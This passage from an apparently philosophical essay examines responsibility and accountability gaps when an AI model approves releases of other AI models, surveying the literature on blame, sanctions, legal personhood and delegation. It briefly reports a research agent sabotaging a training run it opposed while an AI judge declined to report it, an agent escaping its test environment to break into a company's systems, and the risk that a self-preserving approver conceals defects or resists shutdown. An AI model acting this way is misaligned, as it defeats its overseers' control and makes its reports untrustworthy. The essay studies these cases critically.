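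That remark applies less well to acceptance decisions. A company accepts only a few models a year and can afford experts for each one. It would use an AI approver because the AI judges better than they do, so the difficulty returns in another form when a panel of experts checks the AI's verdict and disagrees. If the panel always prevails, the company has a human approver with an AI adviser, and it loses accuracy whenever the panel wrongly overrules the AI. If the AI always prevails, the check changes nothing. The company could let the panel overrule the AI only when it can point to a definite mistake. This would keep much of the benefit of both, but it would not have prevented the fatal approval in the running example if the experts, like the officer, had found no mistake.

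### Is it enough to know the odds?

Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix any error. The trainer of a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it from outside, and if the network keeps learning during use, the test results go out of date. A company could avoid this last problem with an AI approver by freezing the system and testing the version it will use. But the tests would give the company only an error rate, which Matthias thinks isn't enough. He writes in a note that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it isn't a useful answer to the question of responsibility.

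The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, as *Responsibility gaps and technology* reports. A commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon does, but she controls the risk of such harm, and for Himmelreich that is enough to hold her responsible. The same could be said of directors who install an AI approver. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and the company makes 20 of them, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

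1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

The directors can't know which model the error will involve, but they can hardly call the error unforeseeable. Himmelreich seems to be right about blame, because people blame reckless drivers who had no idea whom they would hit. Still, being responsible for running an 18% risk over several years is different from being responsible for accepting a particular model on particular evidence, and the accountability argument requires someone who is responsible in the second way.

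### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues by elimination against autonomous weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has identified them correctly, and perhaps has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

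The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A system that learns from its surroundings may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

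Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer is responsible for what a merely unpredictable weapon does, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that go astray. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for the choice. Sparrow thinks the machine can't be responsible either, because responsibility requires that it could be punished, punishment requires the ability to suffer, and no foreseeable weapon can suffer in the relevant way.

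He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commanders' control but are too young to be blamed. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer blamed for what it does.

Sparrow's eliminations work in much the same way for the reviewing model. Its trainers disclosed its error rate, the people who relied on it had good reason to, and there is no obvious way to punish the model. But Sparrow's example is an atrocity that he stipulates was no mistake, whereas the fatal approval was a rare error after careful work. If a human panel had weighed the same evidence with the same care and reached the same verdict, nobody would put the panel on trial. So in this case, having an AI approver instead of a human one creates no gap in blame.

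The conclusion changes if the reviewing model overlooks a test result that any competent person would have noticed. A human reviewer who did this would be negligent, but when an AI approver does it, there may be no negligent person, which is a gap in Sparrow's sense. A system can be more accurate than people on average and still make such errors, because the errors that remain aren't necessarily excusable.

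Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that people can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon within the chain of command. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that this kind of answer is limited because many other uses of AI have nobody in a role like the commander's. AI companies fall between these two cases. Anthropic and OpenAI currently give named officers the job of accepting the risk, but a company that abolished the countersignature would remove the role that Schulzke's answer depends on.

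### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this is too narrow and distinguish four problems:

- **Culpability gap.** Nobody deserves blame for a harm, because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control.
- **Moral accountability gap.** People can't explain to one another why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system, for example, can't tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. This is a gap in answerability, and it needs no formal forum.
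- **Public accountability gap.** Officials can't, or won't, explain a decision to a forum in Bovens's sense. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the staff who met the public to programmers and analysts, often in private firms. Some US states used contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain the failures.
- **Active responsibility gap.** This one exists before any harm. The people who build or use a system don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or they realise it but lack the ability or motivation to act.

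None of the four requires a machine that learns, and a large bureaucracy can produce them without any AI. They apply to the running example as follows.

| Gap | The officer countersigns | No countersignature |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | She has an excuse for missing the error, though perhaps not for agreeing to sign within four hours | Blame can reach only people who were careless in building, testing or installing the reviewing model |
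| Moral accountability | She can explain why she signed, but has no reasons of her own for thinking the danger remote | No person has reasons for accepting this particular model |
| Public accountability | An inquiry can question a named person who knows little | An inquiry can question the delegators about the procedure |
| Active responsibility | She has a duty to look for dangers and no time to do it | Looking for dangers in this model is nobody's job |

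The officer's signature makes little difference to culpability. It matters somewhat more for moral accountability, because an officer who says "I checked the three places that worried me" has at least told the people harmed something about this model.

Much of the public accountability gap existed before AI approvers, because the company is not a public agency and outsiders already depend on redacted reports. Automation adds to the gap by shifting discretion, as it did in the welfare agencies, to whoever writes the reviewing model's instructions, decides how much doubt should lead to a refusal, and picks the past cases used to test it. These choices settle many later acceptance decisions in advance, but investigators looking into one release might never think to call the engineer who made them.

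The two versions differ most in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a borrowed distinction between a gap in obligation, where people don't see that something is their duty, and a gap in virtue, where they know their duty but can't or won't carry it out. The officer who has 72 seconds a page has a gap in virtue, though her character is not at fault. Without the countersignature there is a gap in obligation, because everyone can reasonably assume that watching for problems with this model is the reviewing model's task. A company could close either gap by giving people different jobs and more time, without changing the AI system.

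### Does the gap exist?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap of its own. The survey *Responsibility gaps and technology* explains that he sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for explanations, demanding redress and expressing resentment, which people adapt to the many kinds of individual they deal with. If one response has no suitable target, another may have one, so there is no single gap. His view seems to assume that the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Those who believe in gaps assume the reverse, that a person must have had control and knowledge before others can rightly hold them responsible. The survey found no author who believed in gaps and also thought that the practice comes first, which helps explain why the two camps rarely persuade each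 other.

However, a practice of blaming people can be wrong. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if people began to blame them. Similarly, if a company dismissed the officer whenever the reviewing model made an error, that practice would be unfair. Those who explain responsibility in terms of such practices usually reply that a response must also be fitting, but it is hard to judge whether blaming the officer is fitting without asking what she knew and what she could have done.

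*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) also denies that there are responsibility gaps. It argues that when a machine does harm, either nobody is to blame or the blame belongs to people indirectly involved, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) adds that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap would require that blame is fitting and that nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so the two conditions can't both hold.

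This works fairly well against a gap in blame, but less well against a gap in answerability. A creditor still has a claim on a bankrupt debtor who can't pay. Likewise, people whom a release endangers may have a claim to an explanation that nobody can give, because the company set things up that way.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human in the same position. They say a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody blames young children either. This partly resolves the case of the reviewing model that overlooks an obvious test result. If the model is like a young child, we wouldn't blame it for approving a dangerous model, but we would still want to know who gave it the job.

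On this account, people should worry instead about a control gap. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and an agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not have one, however terrible the crash. The people who build, test and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps.

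By this standard, an AI approver that errs less often than the best human panel is better than the panel, because it exposes the public to less risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we forgive human weaknesses that we wouldn't forgive in a device. But meeting a stricter limit only requires more accuracy. Anyone who thinks something is still wrong with using a very accurate AI approver therefore has to locate the problem in answerability, because there may be none in control.

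### Are the old ideas enough?

A third group of sceptics thinks that negligence and shared responsibility already cover these cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this if the builders took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what counts as reasonable care with a bridge, but that this is disputed for AI. Their reply is especially strong for an AI approver, because people haven't agreed on how many past cases it should pass or how to test it for a kind of danger that no past model has shown.

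Some apparent responsibility gaps are cases where people are responsible, but it is hard to tell who they are or how much each contributed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) contrasts a real gap with the case of someone who steps in chewing gum, where somebody is to blame but nobody can find out who. Another contrast is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The doors had been left open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was flawed. Many people were responsible, and the hard part was working out each person's share. A bad approval could easily look like a gap for the same reason if one team trained the reviewing model, another chose its test cases and a third wrote the assessment. Better records would help show who contributed what, but they would not help if everyone in the records had done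 their job properly.

Kiener even argues, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He relies on strict moral answerability, the duty to explain a harm even without being at fault. He thinks this duty falls on anyone who helped cause the harm and already had a duty to guard against it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the parents an answer, and it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, engineers, testers, regulators and safety consultants may all owe an answer. Each person's duty to answer doesn't shrink as more people share it, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty.

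In the running example, then, someone owes the injured an answer with or without the countersignature. But Kiener accepts that the answer may be very short, perhaps only that the person did her best and failed for reasons beyond her control. Twenty people could each truthfully say this even if none of them had weighed the evidence about the model that caused the harm.

### The argument since 2025

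Recent writers have mostly extended the old positions to AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) repeats Matthias's point that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is a very high standard, since people hold managers responsible even though no manager has complete control over her staff.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers stronger evidence of a responsibility gap. People and agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. The paper concludes that responsibility for such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and that it becomes more diffuse when agents trigger one another's actions. An AI approver works in a simpler setting because one company owns the reviewing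 model and assigns its task. The setting becomes more complicated if other agents select the evidence and draft the assessment, as they already do in part.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats the gap as real for agents that may have no human operator, and suggests holding either the AI or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. A reviewing model inside a company has an identifiable owner, so this version of the gap need not arise.

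*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system can't bear any responsibility, so none can pass to it, and all of it stays with people in a more concentrated form. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for verifying what it does. But the fact that the machine can't be responsible doesn't show that some person fairly is, and Sparrow's argument by elimination was meant to show that sometimes nobody is. The operators' share also depends on their being able to verify the output, which the officer could not do in four hours.

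*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Distinguishing knowledge from control is useful here because the countersignature divides them between the officer and the reviewing model. The officer can stop the release, but she has no independent grounds for doing so. The reviewing model has gone through all the data, but it can't release anything without her signature. Matthias wanted one person to have both knowledge and control. Without the countersignature, the reviewing model comes closest to having both, but on Sparrow's view it can't bear the blame, because nobody can punish it.

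Believers in a responsibility gap and sceptics could agree on a lot in practice. Both would blame a company that installed a reviewing model without testing it. Both would find it unfair to punish the officer for an error she couldn't have found, though they might fault her for accepting the deadline, as people fault a drunk driver for getting into the car. Both also have reason to want the company to say beforehand who will be accountable for what.

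The sceptic and the believer would still disagree about the case where everyone took proper care. The sceptic sees an accident, like the sober driver's, while the believer thinks the injured have suffered a further wrong because the company chose a procedure that left nobody to answer for the decision. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and he condemns a weapon only if using it typically leaves nobody responsible. So it matters what errors an AI approver typically makes and whether careful human reviewers would have made the same ones. If they would have, even Sparrow's standard gives little reason to prefer the humans as targets for blame.

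### A verdict is not a missile

*Responsibility gaps and technology* observes that this debate has largely been limited to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Both act directly on the world, whereas an AI approver issues a judgement that people then act on.

The responsibility gap is in some ways narrower for an AI approver than for a self-driving car. The car brakes or fails to brake before anyone can intervene, but people can usually question an approval or refuse to proceed before it leads to harm. They can also withdraw the model later. Each week they keep it on sale after a warning sign, they are making a new decision with new evidence, and the approver's error doesn't excuse it. These later decisions help least when a model does all its damage at once.

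Putting people between an AI's verdict and the harm does not by itself close the responsibility gap. Matthias's cancer program, like an AI approver, gave only a judgement, and he thought it left a gap. Sparrow considers a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire, using a display on which an AI system has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong. The officer who countersigns an AI's approval is in the same position. Her signature makes the decision look human, although the AI's judgement settled it. This hides the gap and may also do harm, because the public will think that somebody has checked the decision, whereas without the countersignature it would be clear that nobody had.

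Another difference makes the approver's case worse than the car's. To show that a self-driving car leaves no gap, sceptics trace responsibility to the people who designed, tested and regulated it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call these people "enablers", as distinct from the operators who run a machine. An approver is an enabler. The new model is already an autonomous system whose makers can't predict everything it will do, and the human who accepted it is one of the people everyone would turn to after a disaster. An AI approver takes that person's place. Sceptics can still trace responsibility to the designers and directors, but no longer to the person whose job was to look at the whole case. If AI systems also take over the design and testing, the sceptics' argument will depend almost entirely on the delegators, and on whether their responsibility can extend that far.

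The comparison with weapons also fails because the time pressure is different. Sparrow expected human oversight to disappear because combat would become too fast for it and because an army that kept it would lose to one that did not. A pilot under fire has seconds to decide, but the officer had four hours because her company wanted an answer by then. An AI company that waits may lose customers to competitors, but it can still give the officer two weeks, her own experts and access to the data. She might still miss the error, but she could then give her own reasons for accepting the model.

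## Could an AI system itself be held to account?

The inquiry into the fatal release could also question the reviewing model. If the model could answer for its verdict as fully as a person can, a company could use an AI approver and still give the people at risk everything they are owed under the accountability argument.

### Can it give its real reasons?

Whether a model's explanation matches the way it reached its verdict is partly an empirical question. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which found that language models can reliably discover their own goals by introspection. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model's account of a particular verdict is true.

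An inquiry can test an AI approver's explanation by rerunning the decision, which it can't do with a human officer. Suppose the explanation is that one test result led to the verdict. Engineers can remove that result, run the same version of the model several times on otherwise identical evidence, and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict shows that the result mattered, which no one can establish for a human officer, but it doesn't show that the result mattered for the reason given in the explanation.

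The check depends on records and on who controls them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends an "ethical black box", which Winfield and Jirotka proposed. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it logs a system's inputs and internal state. Kun describes a case without one, in which the Houston school district rated its teachers with a private firm's secret algorithm and used the ratings to decide on pay rises and dismissals. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers won in court, but only about ten years after the district introduced the software.

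The running copy of a model that approves a release, usually called an instance, finishes its work that day. An inquiry held months later would have to question another instance, which would have only the logs of the case, or a newer version of the model, which might have judged the case differently. The inquiry loses its main witness if the company has deleted the old version. Even if the old version still exists, the company could retrain it before the hearing, which goes well beyond what lawyers can do with a human witness. An outside body that held a sealed copy of the model and its records would solve most of these problems.

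### Can a duty bind it?

The law currently imposes no duties on AI systems. LawAI, a research institute, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, because the law imposes duties on persons and neither is one. It proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties without being persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) praises the aim but doubts that developers can simply design such systems not to break the law, because nobody can reduce the behaviour of a system trained by deep learning to fixed rules.

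A legislature could create the legal duty by statute. Whether an AI system can have a moral duty is a separate question, and List gives three conditions. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to make them, and have control over its choice. The reviewing model seems to meet the second condition, and without a countersignature it meets the third as well. List wrote in 2021 that early AI systems did not come close to meeting the first, but he saw no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't.

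Meeting the first condition might not make a system a better approver, because an approver also needs to be faithful to its role. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes simulations in which Anthropic gave a research agent a training run that the agent opposed. The agent sabotaged the run, and an AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report it because the judge shared the objection. The judge arguably made a moral judgement and responded to it, as List's condition requires, but it failed in the duty its designers gave it.

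List would let regulators license autonomous systems for high-stakes work if the systems meet his conditions or if legal representatives take full responsibility. Either way, assets or insurance would have to back the arrangement. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. The objection is fair if the aim is safety, since a company can test an approver's accuracy without settling whether it is a moral agent, but it doesn't help if the aim is to have the approver itself answer for its decisions.

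### What would punishing it achieve?

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions that a state might use on AI agents, including disabling, deregistering, modifying or destroying them, and confiscating their assets. The measures available against a reviewing model serve some purposes of punishment much better than others.

| Purpose | Retraining | Withdrawal from use | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
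| Retribution | Changes the system without making it pay for anything | Takes away nothing that the system clearly values | May satisfy the public, but it is unclear what the system loses |
| Deterrence | Acts only after the error | Works only if the system has goals that continued use would serve | Needs the same condition, and surviving copies may pursue the same goals |
| Correction | Can remove the flaw from every copy, if engineers find it | Stops further errors at once | Stops further errors, but destroys evidence about the old one |
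| Compensation | None | None | None |

Retribution means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires the ability to suffer, retribution against today's systems is probably impossible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that sanctions on an AI could still satisfy people's need for justice. They might, but the danger is that a company could publicly delete the reviewing model and keep the managers who gave the officer four hours.

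DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, sees this kind of misdirection in discussion of a July 2026 incident. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person had directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. He argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

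The dispute over deterrence is harder to settle. DeBardeleben argues that a human operator's fear for her future affects her before she acts, whereas engineers retrain a model afterwards. He calls retraining a form of engineering feedback, because the model had no job or professional standing at stake when it chose. A system might foresee exactly what a bad approval would do to everyone involved and still have no future of its own to protect. For DeBardeleben, then, a system can be well aligned without being accountable, because alignment concerns whether it will behave well and accountability concerns what happens when it doesn't.

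Arbel and colleagues think the law can deter AI systems whether or not they are conscious. An agent that pursues goals already adapts to whatever hinders it, so it has a reason to avoid a penalty that it learns would set its goals back. But the penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty does.

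Copies of a reviewing model could be like either pair. If all the instances share one goal, shutting down the one that made the error doesn't set back that goal, because the others keep pursuing it. If each instance cares only about its own task, the one that approved the fatal release is no longer running, and penalizing the current instances is like punishing Anna for what Betty did. A company that replaces its reviewing model every six months could also announce that it had withdrawn the model as a punishment, when it would have replaced it anyway.

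Punishment is even easier to evade outside a single company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that someone can replace a punished agent with a new instance under a new identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to "phoenix" companies, which fold to escape their debts and start again under another name. Its remedies include compulsory registration, money that an agent forfeits for violations, and records of which agent created which. Evasion would be easier to prevent with an AI approver inside a known company, because a regulator could forbid the company to use that model or anything derived from it.

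Even if the identity problem were solved, we probably shouldn't want an approver that fears sanctions. A penalty gives a reviewing model no new reason to judge models correctly if that is already its only goal. If it also wants to stay in use, the penalty gives it a reason to hide its mistakes and to please the company that chooses the next reviewing model, which is the same company that wants its new model approved. DeBardeleben warns that a system with strong incentives to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal defects. We can't hire human officers without similar motives, but an AI approver would have them only if its developer deliberately added them or left them in place.

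Measures against an AI system work best when they aim to correct it. Kun adds a final step to the usual account of accountability, in which the forum's judgement leads to an update of the AI. He regards reward and punishment only as tools for improving future conduct. If better conduct is the only aim, retraining is arguably better than a sanction, because it can change every copy of the reviewing model, while dismissing one human officer only warns the others.

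But the retrained model is a new version, and the old version's record no longer vouches for it. Suppose the old version was wrong in 1 case out of 100, and the company wants to be 95% confident that the new one is wrong in fewer than 1 out of 200. The testers would need about 600 independent cases in a row without an error, since

0.995^598 ≈ 0.05

A company that accepts a few models a year would have to construct nearly all of those cases. The people who build the cases and decide what counts as a pass would then be correcting the AI system.

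An AI system can compensate victims only if it has money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* borrows the *peculium* from Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside so that a slave could do business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. This could get money to victims quickly, but the cap on liability is a serious drawback. If the reviewing model has a fund of $100 million and its error does $2 billion of damage, the victims receive five cents per dollar lost. The money would also come from the company, so holding it in the model's name helps victims only if the company couldn't otherwise pay.

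### Would legal personhood help?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and three colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more limited case. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. Their model is maritime law, which can hold a ship liable without anyone having to believe it is conscious. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

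They apply this to useful AI systems that no longer have an owner. People might come to trust a certain AI to supervise other AIs or to settle a certain kind of dispute, and they could keep relying on it after its owner was gone. The system might work well for years with no human oversight, but if it or the world around it changed and it began to do harm, there would be nobody to sue.

The best case for AI personhood, where no responsible human exists, hardly arises for acceptance decisions. If several AI companies relied on one reviewing model and its developer went out of business, those companies would still exist, and each would be about to train or release a model of its own. An inquiry could ask them why they trusted an approver that nobody maintained. Arresting a ship also works because the ship is valuable and somebody wants it back, while an abandoned reviewing model might have no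 assets except some rented computing time.

Opponents of the European proposal feared that people would use electronic persons as shields, and they had a precedent in the International Tin Council. A group of states used this body, which was a legal person, to try to corner the world tin market. The price collapsed, and the council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, and it had no money to recover anyway. They turned to the member states, but the House of Lords found no rule that made the states pay.

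An AI company could limit its liability by registering its reviewing model as a legal person, giving it a small fund and directing injured people to claim against that fund. Courts rarely hold the people who control a legal person liable in its place, and an autonomous system may have nobody giving it orders. A law could make the owner liable for whatever the fund didn't cover, but most of the money would then come from the owner, and making the model a legal person would achieve very little.

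### How is a corporation different?

Courts fine corporations and the public blames them, even though corporations, like AI systems, can't feel guilt or go to prison. List thinks corporations and AI systems are similar kinds of agent because both have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. He describes organised groups as artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A company with an ethics committee can judge its own conduct and respond to moral criticism. List suggests that the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster left a gap in responsibility because the law did not treat the ferry company itself as responsible. He uses the same view to support corporate criminal liability in *Group Responsibility* (2019).

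A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives the best answer to this comparison. She argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". When a court fines a corporation, the fine works because it eventually affects people who mind. The directors have to explain the loss to shareholders, bonuses shrink, and someone may lose a job.

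List acknowledges that groups consist of people, whereas people only design and deploy AI systems. He replies that an AI system could become able to discuss its conduct in moral terms in some other way. An AI system could plausibly give reasons and answer questions without having human members, but the people in a corporation also give it something to lose, which good reasoning can't replace.

An AI system has no people inside it, as a corporation does, but this difference matters less than it first appears. A corporation pays damages from its assets, and an AI system with a fund could do the same. Having people inside also doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for a disaster. List says that nobody was found legally responsible to a fitting extent for the ferry disaster, though the company was made up of people.

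Arbel and colleagues propose an entity between the two, a company called an "A-corp" that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so every action would be traceable to it. It would also own the money and computing power that its AI managers need for their goals, which would give them a reason to obey the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that existing statutes on limited liability companies allow an algorithm to direct a company.

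Suppose an A-corp sells approvals of new models, and a court takes half its assets after a fatal error. The owners lose money and may replace the AI manager, which is ordinary corporate accountability. If the owners do nothing, deterrence depends on whether the AI manager's goals require the lost money. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of resources and disappear, leaving those that pursue coherent goals and respond to penalties. This process might work for companies that make thousands of small transactions, but it is a poor way to find a good approver because there are few approval decisions, and one bad one may do enormous harm before the company that made it goes bankrupt.

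Some changes would make an AI approver more accountable without making it a person. An outside body could keep a sealed copy of the system and its records, question the copy after a bad approval, and forbid further use of the system. An insurer or the company could guarantee enough money to compensate anyone injured. These changes would provide explanation, questioning, correction and compensation, but they would still deter only the people around the system.

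The approver could bear a sanction itself only if its goals lasted from one version to the next and a forum could hinder those goals without giving it a reason to deceive. If developers could show both, the claim that AI systems can't be sanctioned would no longer hold. Granting such a system strong rights could still be a mistake. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that if AI systems were full persons with fundamental rights, a manufacturer could not recall a dangerous model in a way that violated those rights. People would then find it harder to withdraw a faulty approver, which they can do today without its consent.

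## Can responsibility pass to the people who chose to delegate?

The main reply to the argument against AI approvers is that somebody chose to use the reviewing model, even if the model itself can't bear a sanction. The company's directors could have kept a human panel. They installed the model knowing it would sometimes be wrong, and they expected to gain from the change. According to the reply, people who knowingly let a machine decide are responsible for the result, much as a gambler is responsible for her losses. If so, it hardly matters that the machine can't answer for its verdict, because the people who installed it can be held accountable instead.

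According to this reply, people can be answerable for a decision they did not make. The reply still needs an explanation of how responsibility for the AI's verdict passes to the people who delegated the decision. That depends largely on what they knew, whether they could really have refused to delegate, and whether they could have foreseen this kind of harm.

### Who presses the start button?

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that a human has to press a button to start each production cycle. In one cycle everything goes to plan, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the car. In another, a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio argues that even then the robots decided nothing, because they only carried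 out a program that allowed them to adapt.

When one person delegates a task to another, responsibility for it normally moves to the person who accepts the task. Calderonio argues that a machine can't accept a task because it can't refuse one, so a person who activates a machine doesn't hand over any responsibility to it. Sparrow thought it could be unfair to blame a commander for what an autonomous weapon chose to do. Calderonio replies that the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

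Calderonio is less confident about the improvised car. He concedes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for behaviour she could not foresee or control "may be too much", and he expects his argument to narrow the responsibility gap but not close it entirely.

The directors have less of an excuse than the person at the button, because the reviewing model did the job they installed it for and the safety assessment had considered this kind of harm. But it is unclear whose choice counts as pressing the button. Calderonio looks for the last human choice that contributed to the harm. If an officer countersigned the approval, that choice was hers, and she knew very little; otherwise, it may have been made by a junior engineer who submitted the files for review that morning.

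In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue that people who delegate to a machine are responsible for what it does, regardless of who acted last. In their view, a society grants freedom of action only to those who can recognise the same freedom in others and can face blame or punishment for violating it. A machine can do neither, so its user lends it her own right to act and answers for what it does with that right. A good record does not reduce this responsibility, just as an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible if she does something wrong.

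This explains why "the machine did it" is a poor excuse, but it doesn't make the delegators more responsible than if they had made the decision themselves. A careful human panel would deserve no blame for the same rare error, so the directors deserve blame only if delegating the decision was itself a mistake.

### Was the earlier choice at fault?

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. People still blame him, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. It requires that the person freely made an earlier choice that was already blameworthy, and that he could foresee roughly this kind of harm when he made it.

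It is hard to find fault with a careful delegator. Drinking before driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely, but it isn't obviously wrong to install a judge that is more accurate than any human panel. Tracing therefore makes the directors responsible if they skipped the tests or ignored a warning, whether or not the decision was countersigned. It may also make the officer responsible, because she agreed earlier to a four-hour deadline, and did so freely if she could have insisted on a week.

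Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, separates two questions that accounts of tracing usually combine. The first is whether an outcome is attributable to a person, meaning that others can properly judge her by it. The second is whether she deserves blame for it. Porter traces attributability to everyone who takes part in the decision to delegate, including the people who designed, constrained and approved the system and the person who put it to use. The outcome remains attributable to them even if they later lost control of the system and could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.

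Under Porter's strict test, delegators deserve blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if their purpose did not justify exposing others to the risk. Two companies could therefore install the same reviewing model, suffer the same error and deserve different amounts of blame. A company probably had a good enough purpose if it delegated because the model catches more of the dangerous systems than its experts do, but probably not if it delegated to release four days ahead of a competitor. The minutes of the board meeting might show the company's reason.

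### What should they have found out?

A doctor who gives a dangerous dose because she hasn't read the new guidelines can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know. Her ignorance is culpable if she had a duty to find out, had a fair chance to do so, and would have acted differently if she had known.

Directors who install an AI approver usually have months and plenty of money to prepare. They could commission tests with models that hide their actions, ask whether the reviewing model tends to miss the same flaws as the models it reviews, and listen to staff who opposed the change. If any of this would have revealed the weakness behind the fatal approval, they are to blame for not knowing about it, and the officer's signature does not excuse them. But in the example, the reviewing model's assessment of the danger was as careful as anyone's could have been, so the directors probably could not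 have foreseen this approval through more testing.

Porter adds that even regulators struggle to estimate the risks of such complex systems, so an inquiry might judge the directors by a standard nobody had stated when they acted.

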